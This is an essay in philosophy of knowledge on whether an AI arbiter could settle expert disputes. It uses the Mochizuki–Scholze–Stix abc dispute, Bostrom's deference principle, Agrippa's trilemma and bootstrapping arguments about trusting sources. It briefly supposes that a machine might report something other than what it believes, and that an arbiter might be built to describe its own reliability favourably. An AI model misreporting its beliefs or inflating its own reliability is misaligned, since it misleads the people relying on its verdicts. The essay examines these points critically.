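# Could an AI End Disputes Between Experts? Regress, Trust and the Authority of a Machine Arbiter

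## What it would mean for an AI to end a dispute between experts

Experts in the same field sometimes still disagree after hearing all of each other's evidence and arguments. An old idea is to put the question to a better reasoner than any of them and accept its answer, and some people now propose an artificial intelligence for that role. Whether this could work depends partly on how good the machine would be, and partly on how much weight its answer should carry with someone who was sure of the opposite. The second question belongs to the theory of knowledge, and philosophers have long worked on parts of it in debates about scepticism, testimony and the authority of experts.

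### The dispute over the abc conjecture

One well-documented case concerns the abc conjecture in mathematics, which is about whole numbers a and b that share no prime factor, and their sum c. The product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c is usually bigger than c. An exception is 5 + 27 = 32, where the product is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. According to the conjecture, for any exponent greater than 1, only finitely many of these sums have a c larger than the product raised to that exponent.

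In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University announced a proof based on his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). In 2018 two German mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, said the proof had a gap that nobody could repair, at Corollary 3.12 in the third of his four papers. They had worked through the roughly 500-page argument and gone to Kyoto to discuss it with him. According to Lenta.ru's *«Японский Перельман» ошибся* (2018), a Russian summary of reporting by Quanta Magazine, Mochizuki replied that the two had checked in haste and misunderstood something fundamental, because they matched up objects that the theory treats as different from the start.

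Another mathematician, Joshi (2025), tried unsuccessfully to settle the dispute in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, which found both sides at fault. The proof compares and averages over many structures of a certain kind, and Joshi argued that Mochizuki never adequately showed that more than one exists. According to Joshi, Scholze and Stix saw this problem but wrongly concluded that there could not be many.

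On 31 March 2026 a research centre at an online university in Japan announced LANA, a project that aims to end the controversy from a neutral position. The team wants to rewrite the theory in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by explicit logical rules. ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of the team's progress. One core member, Yuichiro Hoshi, works at Mochizuki's institute and is responsible for explaining the theory to the others. Two more, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, had led an earlier Lean project that began as a challenge from Scholze. The team had been working in earnest since September 2024 and kept getting stuck at the same point, which it could now state precisely but could not get past. Topaz said they did not know whether this was a real gap in the proof or a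 limit of their own understanding. Hoshi located the problem in the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12, which is about where Scholze and Stix had stopped.

Mochizuki, the proof's author, also has a Lean project, but while the other team is using Lean to check whether the proof works, he hopes it will get people to see that it does. In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) describes the logic of the theory as rather simple and does not regard verifying it as the main point. He values Lean as a means of communication and as a record that misreadings cannot distort and that is independent of social and political structures among mathematicians. He is a party to the dispute, and in April 2026 his group's code was still a skeleton that he did not consider ready for the public.

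Lean only checks proofs that somebody has written out in its language, and Commelin distinguished it from generative AI, which can make things up. Suppose someone built a different sort of machine, one that could read the four papers, the objections, Joshi's report and the LANA team's notes, and then answer whether Corollary 3.12 follows. If it answered no, would the dispute be over?

### Three things that "ending a dispute" can mean

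An *expert dispute* is a disagreement between people competent in a field that persists after they have exchanged their evidence and arguments. An *arbiter* is whoever or whatever they ask to say which side is right. An *oracle* is an imagined AI arbiter that answers every question it is asked, though not necessarily correctly.

In one sense, a dispute ends when the parties stop arguing. This has largely happened with abc, although the disagreement remains. Peter Woit of Columbia University says in his blog post *ABC is Still a Conjecture* that mathematicians lost interest and moved on after Scholze and Stix had shown the flaw, and that only a small circle still defends the proof. *Eine neue Geometrie*, a report in the German magazine Spektrum, likewise finds that most of the field considers the conjecture open and that hardly any expert will talk about the matter. It also calls the situation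 deadlocked, which seems fairer than saying that the field has moved on. Kiran Kedlaya, another core member of LANA, kept in touch with some of the experts during the quiet years and came to think that the supposed inconsistency came from a miscommunication. He still regarded the theory's status as unresolved.

A dispute can also end in *finality*, when a rule closes it and nobody will hear a further challenge, whether or not the ruling is true. A court of last appeal has this power. Mathematics has no such court, and its nearest equivalent is probably the refereed journal. Mochizuki's papers appeared in a journal in 2021, but Woit told his readers not to believe them.

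The LANA team has the more demanding goal of *resolving* disputes, which means giving every party sufficient reason to accept the same answer. Whether the reasons are sufficient doesn't depend on how anyone responds to them. A stubborn mathematician could keep arguing despite having sufficient reason to concede, and a tired one could concede without it. Even when a dispute is resolved, the answer could be false, since good evidence sometimes misleads everyone.

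Different people may also need different reasons to be convinced. Scholze might be convinced by a version of the corollary that he can follow line by line. A number theorist who only wants to use the abc conjecture, and doesn't intend to read 500 pages, needs a reason to believe the people who did read them. Kedlaya said that checking difficult proofs has come to depend on "a fragile web of trust among mathematicians", and he worried that unreliable language models could damage it. An oracle's verdict would be one more piece of testimony to take on trust, unless it came with something the parties could examine for themselves.

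Most of the philosophical argument about AI arbiters concerns resolution, which requires a verdict that gives the disputants sufficient reason to stop disagreeing. The objection that every judge needs a further judge to vouch for it challenges the claim that an oracle's word could give anyone such a reason. It doesn't apply to courts, whose rulings bind without a voucher. Resolution is also at issue when people ask whether they could establish an arbiter's reliability without relying on it, or check its answers without having to trust it at all. The debate over deference concerns resolution for a single disputant, and what that person ought to believe on hearing the verdict. When people hear the same verdict and still disagree, we need to know whether they lacked sufficient reason or had it and would not stop. Whether "the AI says so" is a good argument depends on whether one party can give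 another sufficient reason by repeating what the machine said. Finality, which a binding ruling can provide without resolution, matters most for questions that no reasoner can answer but on which somebody has to act.

### The case for thinking it could work

The seventeenth-century philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz gave the classic statement of the hope that calculation could end disputes. In *The True Method*, probably written in 1677, he held that knowledge depends on proof and that finding proofs takes a method which not everyone knows. In a passage that the quotation website Today in Science History reproduces in Robert Latta's 1898 English translation, he argued that the right method would replace vague words with fixed symbols and complicated reasoning with simple calculation, so that every fallacy would become a mistake in arithmetic. Two philosophers who disagreed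 would then have no more need to argue than two accountants do. They could take up their pens and say to each other, "Let us calculate," with a friend present if they liked.

Leibniz's proposal is better than its reputation for naivety suggests. Neither philosopher has to trust anyone, because the friend has no vote and each philosopher can do the sum. Both end up with the same reason for the same answer, which would resolve the dispute in the full sense. Leibniz also speaks of imposing silence on the sects, which is a lesser achievement. The difficulty comes earlier, when the two philosophers have to agree on what the symbols stand for. The LANA team has been working on roughly this problem. Its leader, Fumiharu Kato, said that putting the theory into Lean means clearing out ambiguities and filling in steps that the text omits, and that a theory this contested can't be translated mechanically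 but has to be understood first by its translators.

Leibniz's disputants do their own calculating, whereas the philosopher Nick Bostrom would have us defer to a machine. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* proposes a "principle of epistemic deference", which an entry on the EA Forum summarises. The principle holds that a superintelligence, a mind far better than ours at nearly everything, would have beliefs more likely to be true than ours, so we should defer to its opinion whenever feasible.

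Suppose two experts are each right 70 per cent of the time on a certain kind of yes-or-no question, and they disagree on one. An onlooker who knows only this should give each answer even odds. If an oracle that is right 99 per cent of the time, and whose errors are independent of theirs, then sides with one expert, the odds in favour of that expert's answer become 99 to 1. The other expert should accept about the same odds, unless they have some special reason to think their record on this question is better than their rival's. Bostrom's principle is appealing because, if everyone followed it, everyone would reach the same answer and have good reason to accept it.

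But both experts need grounds for the 99 per cent figure, and asking where those grounds come from starts a regress. They also need to know that the machine is reporting what it believes. Bostrom's premise is about the quality of a superintelligence's beliefs, and a machine could have excellent beliefs and say something else.

Tsai and Ku (2024) propose a milder version of the principle in *Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it*. Responding to the worry that AI will erode *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, they suggest heeding a superintelligence's output whenever possible while exercising one's own reason as much as possible. This sounds sensible but gives little guidance when the output conflicts with one's own reasoning, which is the case that matters to at least one side in an expert dispute.

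Another argument does not depend on superintelligence. A reader asked the blogger Ben Goldhaber why smarter AI assistants should lead people to the truth when groups trying to find it now so often fail to agree. In *Epistemics at Scale*, Goldhaber replied that many of these disputes could be settled, but people run out of time, energy and attention first. His example is double crux, a technique in which two people look for a fact that would change both their minds. If they disagree about whether a lake is safe to swim in, the crux might be whether it has crocodiles. Goldhaber has tried this often and says that it rarely works, and that after an hour people shrug and say they at least understand each other better.

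He proposes that software put in the extra hours. An AI agent that knows its user's views would search the literature, argue the case with agents representing other people, build very large trees of argument and report back on where the disagreement really lies. To show how long thorough argument can take, he points to the preparation of a US Supreme Court case, which a chatbot estimated at 750 to 2,100 hours. People can't spend that long on every dispute, but agents perhaps could.

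The abc dispute gives this diagnosis considerable support. Mochizuki complains of a vicious circle in which mathematicians will not study the theory seriously until they have some confidence that it is correct, but cannot understand its logic without studying it in detail. Kedlaya says that community efforts stalled partly because progress was slow. A machine that never gets bored would break that circle. After more than a year of intensive discussion and boot camps in four countries, LANA's members can now say exactly where they are stuck, as Goldhaber would predict, but the extra attention has not settled that point.

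His Supreme Court comparison also has another problem. The hours of preparation do not bring the two sides to agree, or even the nine justices, who vote and often publish dissents. The case ends because the court's word is final. Goldhaber concedes that some people's pictures of the world may be too far apart to reconcile, however long the agents talk. He says his own belief in free markets rests on a thousand examples, and losing any one of them would not make him give it up. He hopes scale might help even there, if a thousand examples can be set against another thousand, but he reports no trial of this.

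### Why the question has become practical

People already use chatbots as arbiters in a small way. Henderson, in *There is no oracle*, describes online debates in which one side quickly asks an AI and announces its answer, and anyone who still objects seems faintly impious, like a Greek who doubted Apollo's oracle. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, expects the habit to spread. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'AI Snake Oil' author sees chatbots evolving into a 'truth oracle'*, reported for Fortune in October on his keynote to a conference on journalism and computing. Narayanan forecast that chatbots could become the default place to settle factual questions, and that many people would treat them as a "truth oracle". He put the wider shift about a decade away.

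His reasons were mostly about engineering. Chatbots now combine a language model with tools that search the web, retrieve documents and run code on data, and mistakes that were common a year ago have become rare. He compared this to Wikipedia's change from a source that nobody trusted to a fairly authoritative one. He noted that users on X already settle arguments by asking Grok, the platform's chatbot, and said they are mostly conservatives with little trust in the established news media. But he added, "I'm not saying it's inevitable. I'm not saying it's a good thing."

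The forecast is about what people will do, and it could come true whether or not they have good reason to do it. It mainly covers questions such as who is running for office, which a machine with a search tool can answer from existing records. Narayanan expects people to keep handling contested questions, and he told the journalists in the room that these would make up much of their remaining work.

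## The regress of reasons and the regress of credentials

If someone puts a contested question to a machine, the losing side will probably ask why it should believe the answer. Greek sceptics asked the same question about human authorities some two thousand years ago, and they had a short list of objections to any reply. Philosophers have since answered those objections in several ways, but they still disagree about which answer is right.

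### Agrippa's five modes

The list survives in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* by Sextus Empiricus, who probably lived in the second or third century CE. He set out five "modes", or patterns of argument, and credited them to the later Sceptics without naming an individual. Another ancient writer, Diogenes Laërtius, named Agrippa as their inventor.

Two of the modes, discrepancy and relativity, give grounds for doubt. Discrepancy means that ordinary people and philosophers persistently disagree about the matter. Relativity means that how a thing appears depends on the observer and the surroundings, so its appearance doesn't settle what it is really like. The other three modes apply to anyone who tries to answer the doubt. If each proof needs a further proof, the series never ends. If a proof depends on the thing it was meant to prove, it is circular. If the arguer assumes something without proof,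 it is only a hypothesis. Philosophers now call these three modes Agrippa's trilemma.

Suppose Ruth tells Carl that a lake is safe to swim in. He asks how she knows, and she says there are no crocodiles in it. He asks how she knows that, and she says the water is too cold for them. She heard this from the warden, who measures the temperature every week. Carl then asks how the warden knows that his thermometer works. Ruth can say that he checked it against a better thermometer, but then Carl will ask about the better one. She can say that it must work because it shows that the lake is cold, but that is what she was trying to establish. Or she can insist that it works and refuse to give a further reason.

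Sextus Empiricus applies the same arguments to disputes. He asks the parties whether anything can decide their controversy. If they say no, they have admitted that they should suspend judgement. If they say yes, he asks, "by what is it to be decided?" His example is a dispute about something we perceive. If another perception is to settle it, that perception needs confirming too. If the intellect is to settle it, the intellect is also disputed, and anyone who uses the senses to confirm it is arguing in a circle.

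He was hardest on people who stop giving reasons and just assume something. Someone who assumes a thing without proof, he argued, deserves no more belief than someone who assumes the opposite. If the assumption is true, failing to prove it makes it look suspicious, and if it is false, everything built on it is rotten. He also argued that if assuming things were enough, we could assume the conclusion directly.

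Sextus Empiricus wanted people to stop holding opinions, which he thought would bring them peace of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* explains that modern sceptics ask whether knowledge is possible, while Pyrrhonists like him ask whether belief is rational. A Pyrrhonist could therefore object to an oracle without claiming that its answer is wrong. He could even grant that the answer looks right, as Sextus granted that honey seems sweet and questioned only whether it is sweet in its essence.

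One of his arguments applies to the best reasoner available at any given time. When someone puts forward a theory that he can't refute, he replies that the theory already existed before the founder of its school was born, although nobody could yet see that it was sound. The opposite theory may likewise exist now without anyone seeing that it is sound. The same could be said of an oracle, since a better one built next year might reverse its verdict. That possibility shows that the verdict could be wrong, but it doesn't make the two answers equally likely. If an oracle is right 99 per cent of the time, the chance of a better successor is a poor reason to give its answers only even odds of being right.

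### The problem of the criterion

To tell true beliefs from false ones we need a reliable test, but to know that a test is reliable we must already know some truths to check it against. This is the *problem of the criterion*, and its earliest surviving statement is also in the *Outlines*. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm put it as two questions, what we know and how we know it, each of which seems to need an answer to the other first. Particularists begin with clear examples of knowledge and work out a test from them, while methodists begin with the test. Sceptics say that neither starting point is justified.

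The dispute over the abc conjecture is a small version of this problem. It is hard to choose judges for Mochizuki's proof without first taking a view of the proof. The sensible judges would be people who understand his theory, but the two sides disagree about who those people are. Mochizuki says that Scholze and Stix, who claim to have found a gap in the proof, misunderstood something fundamental, which would disqualify them. If they are right about the gap, then the mathematicians who find the proof convincing have missed something.

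A particularist would test an oracle by asking it questions whose answers everyone knows and counting how many it gets right. Corollary 3.12 couldn't be one of those questions, because Scholze and Mochizuki disagree about the correct answer. The test has to use easier material, and somebody then has to argue that success on it carries over to disputed questions. A methodist would decide in advance what a good reasoner is like, perhaps consistent, well read and free of any stake in the outcome, and would accept whatever such a reasoner concluded. But a methodist asked why those qualities lead to truth would probably cite cases in which they did, which is the particularist's procedure.

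### From reasons to credentials

Halfway through her conversation with Carl, Ruth moved from facts about the lake, the crocodiles and the cold water, to her sources, the warden and his thermometer. Carl wanted to know whether he could rely on those sources. The *regress of reasons* is the demand that each reason for a claim have a further reason to support it. The *regress of credentials* is the demand that a further judge certify each judge's reliability. Philosophers often conflate the two demands.

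An oracle would handle the regress of reasons very well. A mathematician who asked it why Corollary 3.12 doesn't follow would get a reason, then a reason for that reason, and so on for as long as she kept asking. In mathematics, she would eventually reach the axioms. If she could follow every step herself, she wouldn't have to trust the machine, so its credentials wouldn't matter.

If she can't follow the steps, however, each new reason is another statement she must take on trust, and it needs the same backing as the first. The oracle can always supply another reason, but that doesn't answer her question about its credentials.

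The objection to settling a dispute by oracle can then be set out in five premises:

1. The parties should accept the oracle's verdict only if they have reason to think the oracle reliable.
2. That reason comes either from the oracle or from somewhere else.
3. If it comes from the oracle, it is circular and gives them no support.
4. If it comes from somewhere else, they need reason to think that source reliable too, and the same choice comes up again.
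5. A series of sources gives them no support if it never ends, if it returns to an earlier source or if it stops at one that nobody has vouched for.

It follows that the parties never have sufficient reason to accept the verdict.

The argument applies equally to a doctor, a thermometer, or the eyes with which the parties read the verdict, because none of its premises depends on the arbiter being a machine. An expert who uses it to dismiss the oracle while trusting her own judgement of the proof is inconsistent, since nobody has certified her judgement either. Sextus Empiricus accepted that his doubts applied to his own formulas, and compared those formulas to purgative drugs, which leave the body along with what they purge. Anyone who wants to go on trusting doctors and thermometers has to find a false premise in the argument.

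### Looking for the false premise

Externalists reject premise 1. They hold that a source can give someone knowledge before anyone has shown it to be reliable. According to the best-known version, reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. A small child who sees a dog knows that the dog is there, although she has never wondered whether her eyes are reliable and couldn't test them without looking at something. By the same reasoning, someone who believes a reliable oracle may already know the answer.

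This seems right about the child, and it may be right about an onlooker who has no view on the dispute. It helps the disputants much less. Suppose one of them trusts a reliable oracle while the other trusts an unreliable one that gives the opposite answer. Only the first knows the answer, but neither can offer the other anything except the name of a machine. Externalists also usually accept that a good reason for doubt can take away knowledge that a reliable source would otherwise have given. If the machine rejects a proof that an expert has spent ten years on, she has at least some reason to doubt the machine, because its verdict contradicts the best argument she knows. She needs a reason to trust it that outweighs this doubt. So premise 1 is false of the child but nearly true of the losing side in an expert dispute.

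Foundationalists reject premise 4 as a general rule, along with the last part of premise 5. They think that some beliefs, such as a person's belief that she has a headache or that two and two make four, have support that doesn't come from other beliefs. Hardly anyone could seriously assume that two and two make five, so the old reply that one might as well assume the opposite has little force here. But plenty of people could seriously deny that a given oracle is reliable, so the oracle is a bad place to stop the regress. The parties might do better to stop at abilities they both already trust, such as counting, reading and ordinary memory, if those are enough to find out how well the machine has done, which depends on the machine and the question.

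Coherentists object to how the argument treats circular reasoning. They think beliefs support one another, like the answers in a crossword, without any one of them having to come first. They are partly right, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose two machines are each right 70 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. If they agree on an answer that started at even odds, its probability rises to about 84 per cent (odds of 49 to 9). If a third such machine agrees, it rises to about 93 per cent. But if we knew that each machine was no better than a coin toss, agreement among three hundred of them would leave the odds unchanged. Agreement can therefore strengthen the credibility of sources only if they already have some. Machines trained on much the same text may also share their mistakes, in which case a second machine's agreement adds little, and an oracle's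 endorsement of itself adds no independent support.

Coherence is also a weak way to end disputes because each side often has a coherent explanation of the other's mistake, as both sides do in the abc dispute.

### When an endless series does harm

Infinitists accept that reasons go on forever and deny that this is a problem. In their view, a person doesn't have to go through the whole series, as long as there is always another reason available when someone asks for it. Whether this works for credentials depends on what each credential gets from the next.

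Some endless series are clearly harmful. Suppose Carl asks to borrow ten pounds, and his friend agrees to lend it once she has borrowed it from her brother, who must first borrow it from a neighbour, and so on without end. Nobody in the series has ten pounds, so Carl will never get the money. Other endless series are harmless. If it is true that the lake is cold, then it is also true that it is true that the lake is cold, and so on for ever, but the lake is cold whether or not anyone works through the series.

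Credentials are like Carl's loan if the parties may not rely on a judge until somebody has certified that judge, nor on the certifier until somebody has certified the certifier, and so on. The series is harmless if the rule is only that anyone with a particular doubt should be able to get a further check, which is how most people treat thermometers.

Probability complicates the matter, because a judge can be reliable even if its certifier isn't. Suppose that when a judge's certifier is reliable, there is a 99 per cent chance that the judge is too, and that when the certifier is unreliable the chance is still 60 per cent. If *q* is the probability that the certifier is reliable, then the probability that the judge is reliable is

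0.99*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*) = 0.60 + 0.39*q*.

A change in our opinion of the certifier therefore changes our opinion of the judge by only 0.39 times as much. Going from total distrust to total trust in a certifier five steps along the series changes the probability that the oracle is reliable by less than one percentage point. In an endless series of such certifiers, that probability settles at 0.60 ÷ 0.61, or about 98 per cent, and we don't need to know anything about the certifiers at the far end.

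Changing one number gives a very different result. If a judge with an unreliable certifier is never reliable, the formula becomes 0.99*q*. Each further certifier then lowers the maximum possible probability, which falls below a half at the sixty-ninth step and continues towards zero.

So the length of the series matters less than how often judges without a good certificate turn out to be reliable. Someone with experience of judges can estimate that rate and need not worry much about the endless series. But a thoroughgoing sceptic will ask where the 60 per cent figure came from and how anyone gained that experience.

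### An infallible judge of religious disputes

In the 1630s, English Catholics and Protestants argued about a very similar proposal, with a church as the arbiter. Protestants said that Scripture should settle religious controversies. The Jesuit Edward Knott answered that a book can't be a judge, because a judge has to be a living person who can hear the parties, examine the case and declare the result so that each side knows whether it has won. Knott called writing "deaf, dumb, and inanimate" and said that it is still the same after a hundred readings. He accepted that it can serve as a rule, as the law does, but laws need judges, and he held that the judge of religious disputes was the Catholic Church. By these standards a chatbot would do better than a book, since it can at least take further questions.

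William Chillingworth gave the classic reply in *The religion of Protestants A Safe way to Salvation*, which printed Knott's arguments ahead of his own. He had converted to Catholicism in 1628 after another Jesuit persuaded him that the Church was infallible, but he was a Protestant again by about 1634. He asked how Christians were to settle the controversy about the Church itself, including its "notes", the marks by which people were supposed to recognise the true one. If Scripture could settle that, he saw no reason why it couldn't settle other things. He excepted only disputes about Scripture itself, which he left to natural reason.

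In *Mr. Chillingworth's Judgement of the Religion of Protestants*, a 1680 selection of passages from his book, Chillingworth says that Protestants choose a religion first and then a church, while Catholics choose a church first and then a religion. He concludes that, by the consent of both sides, "every man is to judge and choose." Even if the judge is infallible, the people who pick the judge are not. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that a church is infallible should be at least 80 per cent sure that its rulings are true. How much surer they should be depends on how often the church would be right if it were fallible.

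Chillingworth also distinguished finality from resolution, though he did not use those terms. The parties to a civil case must obey the sentence, or at least not resist it, but they need not believe it is just, so any honest and sensible person can be the judge. In religion they would have to believe that the judge had judged rightly, which he argued would require an infallible judge. An AI arbiter would not have to meet that standard, because a very reliable arbiter's verdict can give someone sufficient reason for belief, and fallible people regularly identify reliable doctors and engineers.

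Chillingworth also asked whether the Church could write interpretations of every obscure point that would need no further interpretation. If it couldn't, it wasn't the infallible interpreter that Catholics took it for. If it could, then writing could be clear enough to need no judge, and Knott's general complaint against books was mistaken. An oracle's users could face the same difficulty if they accepted its ruling but disagreed about what it meant.

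Catholics of the period answered the charge that they were arguing in a circle by saying that a believer learns of the Church's authority from a tradition handed down without a break from people who had seen and heard Christ, and not only from the Scripture that the Church interprets. They agreed that he has to use his own reason to find this out, but denied that this makes his reason the authority. If God spoke to someone directly, that person would still have to use his ears and his understanding, and this wouldn't make the message less certain.

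This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but it left the two sides closer than either cared to admit. Chillingworth also relied on universal tradition, which he called "a thing credible of it self", because a book's claim to authority can't prove that authority. He distinguished between a writing's being a perfect rule and anyone's being able to prove it so to us, much as an externalist now separates being reliable from being known to be reliable. Both sides therefore rested their case on tradition, and disagreed about whether it had handed down an infallible judge along with the Scripture. Protestants pointed out that the Greek Church claimed unbroken succession just as confidently as Rome did, and Chillingworth said that he saw "Popes against Popes, Councils against Councils". He also held that there is no surer sign that a point is not evident than that honest, intelligent and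 impartial people still differ about it after mature consideration. This makes it hard to end a dispute by appealing to something self-evident, because disputes tend to be about points that are not evident.

A later Catholic reply, from John Henry Newman (1870), concerns the believer's state of mind. In Chapter 7 of his *Grammar of Assent*, "Certitude", he distinguishes certitude, which is about one proposition, from infallibility, which is a gift covering every proposition in some subject. He is certain of what he did yesterday, although his memory is not infallible, and that two and two make four, although he often gets long sums wrong. In the same way, a fallible person could be certain that the Church is infallible. *Newman the Fallibilist* (2023) argues that Newman, despite his emphasis on certitude, also accepted at least a weak fallibilism about knowledge.

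Newman's distinction answers the simplest version of the Protestant objection, that people who make mistakes can never be certain they have found an infallible judge. But two people who are certain about different oracles could both accept everything he says about certitude and still have no way to settle their dispute. Unlike his memory of yesterday, the claims of the Church were disputed, and some of the people who disputed them were equally certain of something else. Newman raised this difficulty himself before answering it, remarking that there is no distinct test for telling the false prophet from the true one and that people often change their certitudes.

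### Agrippa's trilemma and opaque models

In *Agrippa's Trilemma Revisited*, Morandín-Ahuerma (2026) applies the ancient argument to machine learning, where he thinks it returns as a combination of three problems he calls opacity, circularity and structural dogmatism. A model is opaque when even its builders often can't explain how it reached its output. Its justification is circular when training, validation and performance measures feed into one another without any outside reference. Structural dogmatism is when people take a model's high performance as proof of truth although they can't see inside it.

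The circularity is the most convincing of the three. His example is the recommendation systems of companies such as Netflix, YouTube and Amazon. A recommendation affects what people watch or buy, and their behaviour then goes back into the system as evidence that the recommendation was good. An AI arbiter could get into the same loop. If experts began to defer to it while its makers kept testing it against expert opinion, its score would rise without its answers improving.

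Opacity is a real problem, but it is different from the regress. A regress needs somebody to keep answering "why?", whereas opacity stops an enquirer at the first "why?". Morandín-Ahuerma is not quite consistent about this. He sometimes replaces the original trilemma's endless series with opacity, and elsewhere keeps the series and identifies it with the constant need for more data to validate results. Opening the black box would not get rid of the trilemma, because people could still ask for reasons to trust the principles they found inside. Opacity can also be compatible with trust, since most people who use a thermometer have good reason to trust it despite having little idea how it works.

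The charge of dogmatism also needs some qualification. Someone who trusts a model because it got 990 out of 1,000 known answers right has given quite a good reason. Relying on that score becomes dogmatic when the questions are unlike the ones in the test. He complains that the criteria for success often come from the same environments as the training, which would weaken the score as evidence. But that is an argument for better tests, not against trusting performance.

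He proposes replacing the demand for complete transparency with three conditions. First, a model's inference should fit the regularities the model has learned and survive small disturbances to the input. Second, supervisors should be able to validate its performance from outside, by criteria that people can trace, and audit how it behaves in other circumstances. Third, people should be able to evaluate its inferences, change them or suspend them. On this view, justification belongs to machines, people and institutions together, and lasts as long as they can correct mistakes. This turns the demand for credentials into its harmless form, where nobody needs a complete set of certificates before starting and people can always raise doubts somewhere.

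But these conditions leave out much that an arbiter between experts would need. A machine that was consistently wrong could satisfy the first. The conditions depend mainly on outside validation, but the supervisors need credentials too, and Morandín-Ahuerma doesn't explain how anyone would establish theirs. He considers the objection that he has replaced truth with mere functioning, and replies that for algorithms truth can only be "the structural stabilization of reliable connections". It is hard to see how this would apply to Corollary 3.12, which either follows or doesn't, however stable the machine's answer is. The power to suspend an inference is a sensible safeguard when a bank or a court uses a model on other people. In an expert dispute, though, the people best qualified to use that power would often be the disputants, and the losing one would have an obvious motive to suspend the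 inference.

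## Whether an arbiter's reliability can be established without relying on it

People trust thermometers because somebody has tested them, and few feel the need to check the testers, then whoever checked the testers, and so on. An AI arbiter could earn trust the same way if both sides of a dispute accepted the test. But somebody has to know which of its answers are right in order to test it, and people usually consult an arbiter because they don't know. They can then easily end up using the arbiter's own answers as evidence of its reliability.

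### Goldfinches and fuel gauges

*Epistemic circularity* means defending a source's reliability with premises obtained from that same source. *Epistemic Circularity*, by the American philosopher William Alston (1986), asks how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The simplest way is to compile a track record. One person believes that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, another checks, and they repeat this for many other beliefs and find, say, that 97 per cent were true. But the second person checks by looking, so the track record also depends on perception. A camera doesn't help, because somebody has to look at the photograph or at any instrument that reads it.

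Less direct arguments have the same trouble. People who rely on their senses make successful predictions, and different observers usually agree about what is in front of them. But they find out whether a prediction came true by looking, and whether other observers agree by listening to them. Alston called a source "basic" if any otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises from that source. He thought memory, introspection and reasoning were probably basic too.

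An AI arbiter is not basic in this sense, at least for most questions, because people can check its answers against what they see, remember and work out for themselves. So Alston's argument doesn't rule out testing the arbiter independently. But it could become something like a basic source for a class of questions if nobody else could answer them, or if everyone who could had learned the answers from it.

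The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* retells an example by Jonathan Vogel that comes closer to this situation. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence that it is reliable. When it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full. She also sees that it reads "full", so she concludes that the gauge was right this time. After doing this repeatedly, she infers from all these correct readings that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and nearly all of them think something is wrong with it.

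In *What's the matter with epistemic circularity?*, Barnett (2013) imagines a driver who can find out how much fuel she has only by reading her gauge. Each day for ten days, she reads it and writes "correct" on a list. Ten observed successes would be excellent evidence that the gauge is reliable, since a gauge that picked at random from five possible readings would be right ten times running only about once in ten million. But she hasn't observed any successes, because she would have written "correct" whatever the gauge showed, even if the needle had been stuck.

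Someone could easily make Roxanne's mistake with an oracle by asking it 300 questions and then asking it to mark its own answers. They could also make the mistake less obviously, by testing the oracle against textbooks that experts had revised with its help.

Stewart Cohen proposed that a source can give someone knowledge only if that person knows the source is reliable, which seems to rule out Roxanne's reasoning. Without a principle like this, Roxanne apparently knows on the first day that her tank is full, since the gauge is in fact reliable, and she can then conclude that it is reliable by steps that are hard to fault. Cohen objects that this makes knowledge too easy to acquire.

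His principle is not quite strong enough, however, because it allows someone to gain knowledge from a source and knowledge of its reliability at the same time. A coherentist could hold that Roxanne comes to know how much fuel she has and that the gauge is reliable at the same moment, when her beliefs fit together well enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that she would go through the same steps as before, just as easily. To rule this out, we would have to require her to know that the gauge is reliable before she can learn anything from it. If we require this for every source, including our eyes, we return to the problem of the criterion, and probably to scepticism.

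Several philosophers have tried to exempt basic sources of belief from the need for independent evidence of reliability. Crispin Wright holds that we are entitled to take the reliability of perception for granted because no inquiry could begin otherwise. Even if he is right, this entitlement doesn't extend to the oracle, since people can inquire without assuming that a particular machine is reliable. In a brief sketch, Barnett suggests that people may be justified in trusting their own faculties without prior evidence of reliability, but not in trusting external sources such as gauges and other people. That would partly excuse an expert who demands evidence of an oracle's reliability but not of her own. The excuse is weaker when she is judging a difficult proof and equally able colleagues have reached the opposite view.

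### A source that vouches for itself

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid said it would be ridiculous to settle whether a man is honest by asking him. Barnett argues that asking a source about itself is no worse in principle than asking it about anything else. Either way, the answer deserves only as much confidence as we already had reason to place in the source, adjusted for how likely each answer was.

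He works this out with an imaginary island where everyone is either a knight, who always answers correctly, or a fool, who answers at random. A visitor meets someone who is equally likely to be either. Across many such people, she should expect three quarters of the answers to be right.

Suppose 400 visitors each meet a different inhabitant, 200 of them knights and 200 fools, and ask, "Are you a knight?" All the knights say yes, and so do about 100 of the fools. Of the about 300 who say yes, 200 are knights, so a yes should raise a visitor's confidence that they have met a knight from a half to two thirds.

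Now suppose the visitors ask about somebody else, who is also equally likely to be a knight or a fool. About 100 of the knights say yes, all correctly. About 100 of the fools also say yes, and 50 of them happen to be right. So 150 of the 200 endorsements are correct, or three quarters. In this example, a source's endorsement of itself is weaker evidence than its endorsement of somebody else, because a fool who is wrong about himself always claims to be a knight.

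The progress from a half to two thirds, which may make Reid seem too harsh, depends on what types of source are possible. Suppose there are also knaves, who always answer wrongly and so claim to be knights, and that the three types are equally common. Among 300 inhabitants, 100 knights, 50 fools and 100 knaves will say they are knights. The chance that a self-declared knight is one has risen from a third to two fifths, but so has the chance that he is a knave. The visitor should still expect half of his other answers to be right, as she did before she asked.

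Barnett also assumes that a fool tosses a mental coin when asked about himself. If fools were vain and always claimed to be knights, the claim would carry no information, and the visitor's confidence would stay at a half. A company that sells an arbiter has an interest in making it describe itself favourably, so we should expect good and bad arbiters to give much the same answer when asked whether they are reliable.

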